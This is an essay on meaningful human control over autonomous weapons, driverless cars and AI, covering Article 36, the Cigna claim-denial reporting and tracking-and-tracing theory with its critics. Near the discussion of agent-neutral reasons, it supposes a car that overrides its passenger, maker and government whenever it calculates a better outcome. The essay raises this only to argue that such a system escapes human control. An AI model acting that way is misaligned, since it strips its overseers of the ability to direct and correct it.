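# Meaningful human control over AI systems: what it requires and how distrust supports it

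## What meaningful human control is and why the phrase arose

Meaningful human control requires people to direct an automated system effectively enough for their control to serve its purpose, such as safety or clear responsibility. A person who approves whatever the system produces does not have meaningful control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention) introduced the phrase in 2013. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence in general, but they have not settled on one definition.

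The demand for meaningful human control would rule out arrangements like one at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna built a system that lets its doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from company documents that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours for all the requests. A former Cigna doctor told Rucker and colleagues, "We literally click and submit." One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

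Many states require medical directors to review patient files, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The Hospitalist reported that members of Cigna's plans have sued in California, alleging that the company leaves this review to an algorithm called PxDx. Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. The case is ongoing, and *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court in October 2026 to let them proceed as a class of 3 million members.

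According to the reporters, the doctor has medical training, the authority to decide and a button to press, but does not have the patient's file open or the time to read it. The doctor therefore signs without making a medical judgement.

### A phrase for British weapons policy

In a study of control over autonomous systems, the philosopher Wood (2026) credits Richard Moyes with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Moyes is managing partner of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons control and is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

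The phrase appeared in *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper by Article 36 about a contradiction in British policy. A minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

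Both statements could be British policy only because the term "human control" is so broad. As Article 36 pointed out, somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous. A government could therefore claim to keep its promise of human control while fielding a weapon that selected its own targets. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out that reading.

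Article 36 listed three requirements. First, the people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. Each click by Cigna's doctors would count as a positive action, but the doctors would fail the first requirement because they lacked adequate information.

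Moyes's organisation asked for this control over "individual attacks", and those words mattered as much as "meaningful". Under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of hostilities, a commander must apply legal judgement to each attack. She must verify that the target is a military objective, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. Article 36 (2016) argued that these duties fall on humans, who cannot fulfil them by programming a machine. On this reading, a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement.

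Article 36 feared that autonomy would gradually broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covered a whole operation. A commander might then judge the operation lawful on its broad expected results even though it contained many strikes that were individually unlawful. This is a good reason to tie control to the smallest unit the law recognises. But the requirement then depends on an unsettled term, as the organisation admits, because nobody has fixed how wide an area or how long a period one attack may cover.

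### Why its authors left it loose

In November 2013 governments met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In its statement to the meeting, Article 36 (2013) urged states to focus on how they would define meaningful human control over individual attacks. On the same day Human Rights Watch (2013) called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", which is slightly different from control over individual attacks. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, later noticed that people were using the phrase without the words about individual attacks. Some speakers might mean control over weapon systems, others control over their critical functions (selecting and engaging targets), and others control over each attack.

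Some of the phrase's vagueness was deliberate. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for treaty delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness of what is going on, does not exercise substantive control. "Meaningful" marks a threshold above both of these cases. Roff and Moyes left its exact position to negotiation because they saw drawing the line as a political choice, not a purely technical one.

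The briefing lists several conditions that raise the level of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users should have accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the setting where it will operate. People must act while that information is still current and have some means of intervening in time. Identifiable people must be accountable for the result, as must the wider organisations that produce and maintain the system. The briefing does not specify how much of each is enough.

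Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody specified the form of control, and suggested that some of the irritation came from diplomats who disliked a formula that states had not initiated. This is a fair defence of the word, but it gives little help to an officer who has to know whether a particular weapon meets the standard. Wood faults Moyes and his organisation for offering only a passing conception of what the phrase requires. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* attributes the opposition of the United States and other influential countries to another cause, the fear that the idea would invite scrutiny of what their militaries already do.

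### In, on and off the loop

Military writers had older terms for the human role, based on a person's position relative to the "loop" of a system's decisions. Wood defines the three positions.

A person is in the loop when they take a direct part in each decision. One example is the Reaper drone that British forces were flying in 2013. The government told Parliament that every use of the drone's weapons depended on a command from the flight crew. A person is on the loop when the system runs without their input but they watch it and can override it at any time. Tesla's Autopilot puts a driver in this position. The car steers itself, but Tesla requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over.

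When humans are off the loop, they cannot guide or override the system after launch. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) explains that sensor-fused weapons work this way. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch. The weapon's sensors then scan that area for anything that matches a stored profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The weapon strikes the first match, which might instead be a tractor or a school bus.

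Being in the loop does not always give a person more control than being off it. Article 36's memorandum gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls very little. Cigna's doctors were also in the loop for every one of their denials. The commander who fires a sensor-fused weapon loses all influence at launch, but if the area is small and the time short, she may know fairly well what the weapon could hit, and may well have more control over the result than the doctors had. Whether limits set in advance are ever enough on their own is disputed, and Wood's study largely defends the view that they can be.

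### The responsibility gap

Article 36's list included accountability from the start. Behind this concern is a philosophical problem older than the phrase, the responsibility gap, which arises when an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004. He was concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Their makers and operators cannot fully predict what these machines will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

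In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers did not intend the attack, the commanding officer did not order it and could not have predicted it, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Yet someone ought to be held responsible for a war crime, so Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

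Roff and Moyes think that much of the difficulty comes from treating machines as agents. If the weapon is a tool, they argue, the existing law of command is mostly sufficient, because it already holds commanders to account for what is under their effective control. They also cite Roff's comparison of advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines, whose handlers can be at fault for failing to train them properly. But while a rule that names a responsible commander in advance guarantees that there is someone to blame, the blame is fair only if she was in a position to know roughly what the weapon would do. The requirement of accountability therefore depends heavily on the requirement of information.

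The Cigna case also shows that poor control need not produce a responsibility gap. If the reporting is right, the doctors could have opened the files and did not, which is an ordinary reason to hold them and their employer responsible, whereas Sparrow's commander has no comparable chance to review the decision. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, later built the best-known theory of meaningful human control around gaps like the one in Sparrow's case. Their theory sets one condition on which reasons a system's behaviour responds to (tracking) and another on which people its outcomes can be traced back to (tracing).

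### Control for what purpose?

The phrase soon spread beyond weapons. Wood finds it in work on medicine, autonomous vehicles and AI in general, though the experts in the UN weapons talks have switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the original too politicised. TU Delft explains meaningful human control with two examples: a hiring algorithm that misjudges an applicant, and a ride service whose prices soar while people flee a terrorist attack. Its researchers write that in both cases we want a way to affect the outcome so that humans can take responsibility for it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat meaningful human control as a principle for all AI and add that human supervision should balance trust in a system against doubt.

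In war, the law of attacks supplied both a unit of control and a reason for it, but neither carries over to civilian uses such as setting taxi fares. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that general calls for meaningful human control have produced equally general descriptions of it, because people seldom say what the control is for. She distinguishes five purposes and wants the purpose stated first, because it determines at what stage of a system's life a person should be involved and what that person needs to know.

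- **Safety and precision.** People are there to prevent mistakes. Where they belong is an empirical matter: wherever their presence reduces error.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Someone must answer for the outcome, or at least be able to explain it. Davidovic separates the two, because software that reconstructs the grounds of a decision can sometimes satisfy accountability, while responsibility needs a person.
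- **Morality and dignity.** Some hold that it wrongs people to be killed by a machine, however accurate. Control then means that a human being is the last link in the chain that leads to a death.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** The people to whom a system is applied should understand it well enough to agree to it or contest it.
- **Institutional stability.** The visible presence of a human gives the public a reason to trust the institution, even if it changes no outcomes.

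Human control over a program that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending, for use in parole decisions, could serve safety or democratic engagement. If the purpose is safety, and officials who can overrule the scores make more mistakes than the program would alone, they should stop overruling individual scores. People should instead test the program before adoption and compare its false alarms across racial groups. That arrangement fails if the purpose is democratic engagement, because the prisoner needs an explanation of his own score and someone with the power to change it who will hear his objection, even if the hearings don't make the program more accurate. An official concerned with safety may only need to know the conditions in which the program tends to go wrong, which would not explain an individual prisoner's score.

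Davidovic accepts that several purposes can lie behind one demand, but her list does not say what to do when they conflict, as they do here. Her fifth purpose, control for the sake of appearances, fits awkwardly in the list because it is close to what Moyes invented the phrase to exclude. Davidovic leaves open whether it is ever a good reason for control. A doctor's signature on a denial that took 1.2 seconds would seem to serve little purpose beyond appearances.

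### Three words, three questions

Scott Robbins, also a philosopher, examines the words "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately rather than looking for the phrase's one true meaning. He finds that each word leaves something open that designers tend to settle without noticing.

"Meaningful" can be read in three ways. It may describe the human, which would rule out a layperson, however alert, as a supervisor of software that reads X-rays. More often it describes the control, and Robbins gives examples of control that is empty. According to research he cites, drivers need on average 8 to 15 seconds to grasp the situation after a cue to take over from an automated car, and a crash can happen in one second. Lack of information can also make control empty. A traveller lost his American visa waiver after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat, and the analyst on the case could not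 tell him why. More time with the file would not have helped the analyst much, because it did not contain the grounds for the flag. On a third reading, "meaningful" refers to the things that matter in life, and meaningful human control requires people to keep for themselves judgements about what is good or beautiful.

Robbins considers whether the human in control should be the designer, the operator, the person subject to the system or the government. The weapons debate concentrated on the operator. A driverless car also affects people who neither built nor run it. A cyclist who meets one at a junction, for example, can no longer catch the driver's eye to check that she has been seen.

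People can control an AI system's outputs, but also its training data, its inputs and the settings in which it may be used. One widely praised program for detecting skin cancer performed badly on darker skin. Of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour, 10 showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give the program's results less weight for patients with darker skin, and so has better control over the diagnosis.

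Robbins ends up with a very broad notion of meaningful human control, which extends to people's control over what counts as a good life. That is too much to ask of any single safeguard, and no inspector could test for it. His three questions are more useful when applied to a particular system. At Cigna, a qualified doctor had control over the final output, so the answers about who the human was and what they controlled look acceptable. The problem was that the control was not meaningful.

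A doctor who trusts the software completely has no reason to open the patient's file. Distrust is therefore thought to support control, because people who are wary of a system, or of those who run it, have a reason to refuse it, limit what it may do and monitor it.

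## Control as responsiveness to human reasons and a responsible person

Article 36 and its allies listed things that people need to control a weapon, such as adequate information and a means of intervening in time, but did not explain why these things amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory that engineers could use as design requirements. They drew on the philosophy of free will, which has long dealt with control because people usually hold one another responsible only for what they control.

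### Guidance control

They started from the theory of guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it. On their theory, responsibility depends on the process that produced the decision to act, which they call the mechanism. A person has guidance control if this mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is her own.

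A mechanism is responsive if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, believe he should go out, and still stay indoors. He recognises the reason, but his phobia stops him from acting on it, which gives him an excuse. Powerful drugs and some brain lesions can excuse people in the same way.

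A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons that are somebody else's, so Fischer and Ravizza also require the person to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must see, based on her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who deliberately settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the method is random, so she has to answer for the result.

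Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with single minds. Santoni de Sio and his co-author extend the idea to a machine together with its operators and interfaces, and treat the whole as one mechanism through which people act. Compatibilism suits this step because it bases responsibility on how the mechanism works, so a mechanism that includes a machine could qualify. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to escape causation, people would lose it whenever they handed a decision to a machine.

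### Tracking and tracing

Tracking adapts the requirement of responsiveness. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that it does. The number of devices and layers of software between a person and the final effect does not matter.

The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that someone knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer won. A viewer who thinks she is watching this year's match turns it off as Federer serves for the match, sure that he has won. He does win this year's final too. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she would have held it even if he had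 lost this year, so she did not know.

A military system tracks the presence of children at a target if it would register them when they were there and would not when they weren't. Good results alone do not show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that had told wolves from huskies without error. When someone checked how it worked, they found that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

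The system has to track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the commander might lawfully attack, her reasons would change and so should the system's behaviour. A system that works with probabilities can meet this standard without being perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on its purpose. If the reporting on Cigna is right, its denials fall far short of this standard, because the doctors would have clicked to deny the claims whatever the patients' files contained.

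Tracing adapts the requirement of ownership. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

Philosophers already used the idea of tracing for drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew that he would drive. With machines, responsibility can also trace to other people. A pilot relies on a collision-avoidance system in emergencies that leave a split second to react. On van den Hoven's earlier view, the pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects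 the check, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. If he did his part but the designers did not understand their own product, responsibility may trace to them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard.

### An automated car with a safety driver

Suppose a company tests an automated car on city streets with a safety driver who can brake or steer at any time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a car should always follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not a driver's personal interpretation of them. The main reason the car must respond to is therefore the public's wish that it not run anyone over.

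Suppose also that the car slows for anyone who steps into the road, at a crossing or elsewhere, and drives on when the road is clear. The driver has trained on this model and knows that its cameras work poorly against a low sun, so she takes over in those conditions. She also knows that people will rightly blame her if she doesn't. The car then satisfies tracking, and the driver's understanding satisfies tracing.

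In another version of the case, the software recognises pedestrians by the white stripes of a crossing, much as the classifier recognised wolves by the snow. Every pedestrian in the training footage used a crossing, so the car passed its tests. The chief engineer has since discovered the fault and knows that the public will blame her for any accident, but she keeps the car on the road to meet a deadline. A man then crosses between two junctions, where there are no stripes, and the safety driver reacts too late to stop the car from hitting him. The tracing condition is met because the engineer understood both the car and her own responsibility, but the tracking condition is not, because the car was responding to the stripes rather than to pedestrians. It is easy to decide whom to blame, but that does not prevent the accident.

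In another version of the case, the software is good again but the people are different. The car slows for everyone on the streets and at the hours of the trial, so tracking holds. The engineers know about the problem with low sun but think the safety driver is responsible for the car's conduct on the road. She agrees, but after a half-day briefing she believes that the car can cope with any light. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the car's limits and feels responsible for its conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Tracing can fail without an accident because its purpose is partly preventive. It is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to stop harm before it occurs, and nobody in this company would think to end the trial before the evening sun.

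Both conditions fail if the company buys the faulty software from a supplier that never examined what the software had learned, and nobody at either firm can find out. After an accident, the company may still name the safety driver as the responsible person because she was closest to the brake. Discussing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that arbitrarily designating the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible would not satisfy tracing. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system has to make it feasible for that person to act on the responsibility.

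Both conditions can hold even if the driver's hands are off the wheel for the whole trip. The brakes respond to the public's reasons through software that engineers wrote long before the trip, and the car can even ignore the driver's wishes, as long as it responds to the relevant reasons of lawmakers or designers. Conversely, a driver who holds the wheel but cannot judge how the car will react has what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call causal control. She affects what happens but lacks the rational control that makes a person responsible.

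Changing a system's environment can also help keep it under meaningful human control. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under such control if the city gives automated vehicles their own lanes, so that it never meets a cyclist. The same reasoning applies to weapons. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell had argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and his co-author thought people could in principle exercise control further in advance and from further away, but doubted that commanders understood autonomous weapons well enough to do so.

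### Near and distant reasons

So far the car has had one main reason to respond to, but most journeys involve several. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed ordering reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour, from "proximal" (near) to "distal" (distant). A wish to brake now is proximal, a plan to be home by eight is more distal, and the aim of travelling safely is more distal still. Distal reasons also include those of other people in society, as expressed in moral and legal norms.

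Kozlovski describes the simple rule that they suggest for a car, which is to act on the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy is on her way home in an automated car and wants to drive, so the car gives her control. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes control back because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety. On this account, taking the wheel from Lucy can preserve human control, since the car is acting on a more distant reason that she presumably shares.

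Taken literally, the rule can give distant reasons too much weight. Suppose Lucy spots a café and wants to stop for coffee, which would be safe and legal but would make her late. Her plan to be home by eight is more distant than her wish to stop, so under the rule the car should drive on, even if she now cares far more about the coffee than about the time. Fixing this could involve considering how much each reason matters to her, which distance does not measure.

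Distance does not settle disagreements between people either. Suppose the passenger wants the car to roll through a stop sign that local drivers ignore. The maker wants the car to drive as the locals do, because hesitant cars annoy customers. The public, through its traffic law, wants every car to stop. On the original account, the law should prevail because cars must always comply with traffic rules. But traffic law leaves many choices open, such as whether to take a short cut past a school. If nobody else claims a say in these choices, the maker will probably settle them when it writes the software.

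Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. In the original paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that the tracking condition is not morally neutral. Two people could agree on every fact about how a car behaves and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, because only one of them thinks the passenger's reasons count. An inspector could apply the condition only after someone with authority had decided whose reasons the car must follow.

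### The thermostat objection

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He imagines setting the thermostat in his office to 72°F. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. That gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Even so, the thermostat seems to be under his control.

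Because a thermostat might seem too simple to count as an autonomous system, Wood also considers a device that uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the device cools the room. He can change the setting only early in the morning, and he forgot to. The colleague suffers, but in Wood's view the device was under meaningful human control all along and its owner failed in his obligations. Similarly, he argues that a man who fires blindly into the air does not control where each bullet lands but does control the gun, and is using that control criminally.

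One reply is that the device does not have to respond to reasons on its own, because the system Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have in mind includes its human operators. Wood and his thermostat together could respond to the colleague's illness, because he would have changed the setting that morning if he had remembered. Forgetting once does not make a person unresponsive to reasons, and guidance control requires only moderate responsiveness. The same reply answers Wood's further point that international law does not require weapons to track reasons. The commander can do part of the tracking, provided her choice of when and where to use the weapon makes up for what it cannot detect.

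The original paper also contains a case much like Wood's. A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon responds to her actual reasons, even though they are bad. She is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control in their sense is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but it does not make the system's behaviour good.

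This second reply answers Wood's case, but it makes control depend on what the commander cares about. Suppose a weapon that cannot tell tanks from tractors is sent where there are both. A commander who wants to spare farmers lacks control over it, but one who does not care whom it hits has control. That makes sense if the purpose of control is to establish blame, since the callous commander deserves more blame. It is strange if the purpose is safety, because people can gain control by caring about fewer things.

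It is hard to judge whether the thermostat tracks Wood's reasons, partly because it is unclear which reasons count as his. Wood wanted to be comfortable, and the device served that wish. He also had a good reason to protect his colleague, which he forgot and the device did not respond to.

### Veluwenkamp's revision

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity about which reasons a system should track. Philosophers distinguish the reasons for which someone acts (motivating reasons) from the reasons that actually count in favour of an action (normative reasons). Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons.

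His revision would reverse the verdict on the unlawful attack. The weapon serves the commander's motives but does not respond to the good reasons against the attack, so tracking fails. Under it, people could no longer gain control by caring about less. The revision is harder to reconcile with Wood's intuition about the thermostat, because a good reason to warm the room does not affect the device. A defender would have to reply that the system includes its owner, who could have acted on that reason in the morning.

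Kozlovski objects that a system which tracked only good reasons would sometimes be intolerable. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino so that he can gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Yet it seems right for a car to refuse a passenger who wants to flatten a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. Both passengers lack a good reason for what they want to do, so requiring the system to track only good reasons does not by itself explain the difference.

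The best answer is probably that an adult's authority over where he travels is itself a good reason for the car to obey. That authority covers the trip to the casino but not the neighbour's garden. Designers could also write such limits down in advance. Kozlovski describes a proposal by Siebert and colleagues for a "moral operational design domain", a set of explicit moral boundaries within which a system works. These boundaries could keep the car off lawns except in emergencies and prevent it from evaluating the passenger's choice of destination. With that addition, Veluwenkamp's revision can handle the gambler case.

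Veluwenkamp himself raises a more theoretical difficulty. He argues that tracking commits the account to agent-relative reasons, which belong to particular people, as a parent has a special reason to feed her own child. On some moral theories, all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone, as a reason to reduce anyone's suffering does. If such a theory is true, there is little point in asking whether a car should track the driver's reasons or the maker's.

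A defender can reply that the account already leaves it to ethics to determine which reasons are relevant, and that an agent-neutral theorist may answer "the ones that everybody has". But this reply weakens the link between tracking and control. A car could be built to override its passenger, its maker and the government whenever it calculated a better outcome for everyone. If its calculations were right, it would track agent-neutral reasons very well, but hardly anyone would say that people controlled it. The tracing condition would not rule the car out either, as long as one engineer understood what it did and accepted the blame. It therefore seems better to keep some reference to particular people and their authority in the tracking condition, even if this conflicts with agent-neutral theories.

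### When reasons do not settle the choice

A designer who has decided whose reasons count, and which of them are good, may still find that those reasons don't settle what the system should do. Kozlovski argues that this possibility has been neglected in the theory of tracking and tracing. He draws on axiology (the theory of value) and rational choice theory, and works with the view that whether a choice is rational depends on how the reasons for and against each option compare in strength. On this view, a rational person chooses the option that is best all things considered, and may pick at random if two options are exactly equally good.

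Joseph Raz pointed out that many choices fit neither description. In his example, someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the choice, and for many people it would not. Kozlovski calls such cases "reasons underdetermination". He thinks they are common in both small choices, such as coffee or tea, and grave ones, such as whether to have an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain.

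Kozlovski imagines an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. The officer can negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each consideration a number and compute the best response, but Kozlovski finds this idea absurd because the considerations may have no common unit, a problem that more information or computing power would not solve.

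He finds the same gap in each proposal for making tracking workable. Veluwenkamp's normative reasons are often the ones that leave a choice open, and moral boundaries reduce the number of reasons without guaranteeing that the rest favour the same option. The scale of near and distant reasons would settle every case only if a reason's place on it measured its weight. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the scale as ordering reasons by how closely they influence behaviour, which need not be a measure of weight. On that reading, they have not invented a false unit of weight, but the scale does not resolve the hard cases.

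Tracing is also difficult when a person acts on a program's advice. Kozlovski borrows the case of Herbert, a manager who rejects an applicant called April on the recommendation of an accredited hiring program. Herbert has no way of knowing that the program is biased against Black women. It would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination (he is not accountable), he cannot explain the program's recommendation (he is not answerable), and the rejection does not express his values (it is not attributable to him). A natural remedy is to design the program to output reasons for its recommendations.

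Kozlovski doubts that this is enough when the reasons do not settle the choice. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and cites A's age. A's age may be a reason to choose A, but citing it does not explain why it outweighed the reasons to choose B. Kozlovski grants that a list of reasons may be enough to make the doctor accountable, since she could check that no plainly bad reason lay behind the advice. To justify the choice or make it her own, she would also need to know how the program weighs one consideration against another.

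The best reply starts from ordinary human choices. Someone who becomes a lawyer when she could just as reasonably have become a clarinettist is in control of her decision and responsible for it. Guidance control requires her to respond to strong reasons, but those reasons need not single out one career. Likewise, a program that excludes every patient the reasons rule out and then selects one of the rest has responded fully to the reasons. Tracing is also less demanding than Kozlovski's organ case suggests. It requires someone to understand what the system can do and what may follow from its use, but not necessarily to be able to explain every output. Kozlovski himself quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

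Kozlovski is right, though, that somebody has to make the choices that reasons leave open. Ruth Chang argues that a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option and so create a new reason for it, as the lawyer does when she makes the law her life. If a program breaks the tie by a rule that nobody consciously chose, no person has made such a commitment. Kozlovski's suggestions include having systems detect these cases and refer them to a person. That suits a hospital with time to deliberate, although he notes that if such cases were common, a system that declined to advise on them could be of little use. He also suggests that designers build in a method for resolving them, such as fixing one of several legitimate interpretations of a vague criterion. A car that has half a second to choose between two acceptable manoeuvres cannot refer the matter to anyone, so a person has to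 choose the rule beforehand.

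## Control set before launch and control during operation

People can control a car's half-second manoeuvre only by choosing a rule beforehand. The same is true of some weapons that operate for hours, because nobody can guide or stop them after launch. In a study first published online in November 2025, Wood argues that such weapons can still be under meaningful human control if people set the right limits in advance. His opponents reply that circumstances change after launch, and that law and morality require someone to judge each particular attack.

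### Limits set in advance

Wood compares autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves. Users cannot call these older weapons back, but he thinks they have control if they take proper precautions. The later and the further away a weapon strikes, the more extensive those precautions need to be.

Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The commander then chooses where the weapon operates and for how long. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when enemy tanks may be in the fields but farmers are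 probably not.

She also decides what counts as a target. She might require all the sensors to agree before the weapon fires, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration. She can upload a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must never strike. These choices don't let her intervene later, but each rules out some things the weapon could otherwise do.

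Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, where people define the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, where the weapon executes them. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. They must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, which excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

According to Wood, a soldier who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square is still in control if it hits a bulldozer, because she knew of that risk and accepted it. She is like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, without being sure that no civilians are inside. Neither soldier fully controls the outcome, but no one ever does. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the soldier with the autonomous weapon may have to be right about a whole grid square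 for hours, rather than about one building for a few seconds.

Wood also assumes that the states, companies and soldiers involved are acting in good faith and trying to obey the law. If we assume bad faith, he says, no rules will matter and there is no point in discussing control. But many people fall in between. An officer who wants to obey the law may still choose too large an area because she is in a hurry or overestimates what the weapon can do, and nobody can correct her mistake after launch.

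### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Wood distinguishes between "will-extending" systems, which a person uses to carry out her own decisions, and "will-offloading" systems, whose output she lets replace her own judgement. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to an officer. The officer sees the recommendation before he has formed a view, and it influences his later thinking. If he also believes that the software is a better judge than he is, he may approve its recommendation without judging the target himself. Software that only recommends targets may therefore leave people with less control than a weapon that fires by itself.

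Wood argues that the two cases differ, even though a senior officer set the parameters of the recommending software too. In Wood's view, the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, because she won't be able to do so later. With the software, people only get involved once it has produced a recommendation.

This distinction is useful, but it is really about how people use a system. Wood accepts that good design and training can help an officer use recommendations without deferring to them. Conversely, a commander using a weapon can offload her will before the launch if planning software proposes a search area and a target profile and she approves both without thinking about them. Limits set in advance are evidence of control only if somebody worked out why they should be set there.

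### Is the demand for control a ban in disguise?

If meaningful human control requires a person to take a direct part in each attack, then by definition no autonomous weapon can be under such control. Wood objects that such definitions look like guidance on how to use autonomous weapons but in effect ban them. He attributes them to Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, both of which ask for control over individual attacks.

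The charge that Human Rights Watch disguises its call for a ban is unfair. Its 2016 memorandum to treaty delegates, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, openly calls for a ban and explains that only a ban can guarantee control over individual attacks. Wood acknowledges in a footnote that such groups also campaign explicitly for a ban.

His objection that the definition covers too much is stronger. Ships and bases have systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and some armoured vehicles have similar protection against rockets. These often work with no human in or on the loop, and few people object to them. If every impact counts as a separate attack, the definition might even exclude ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area.

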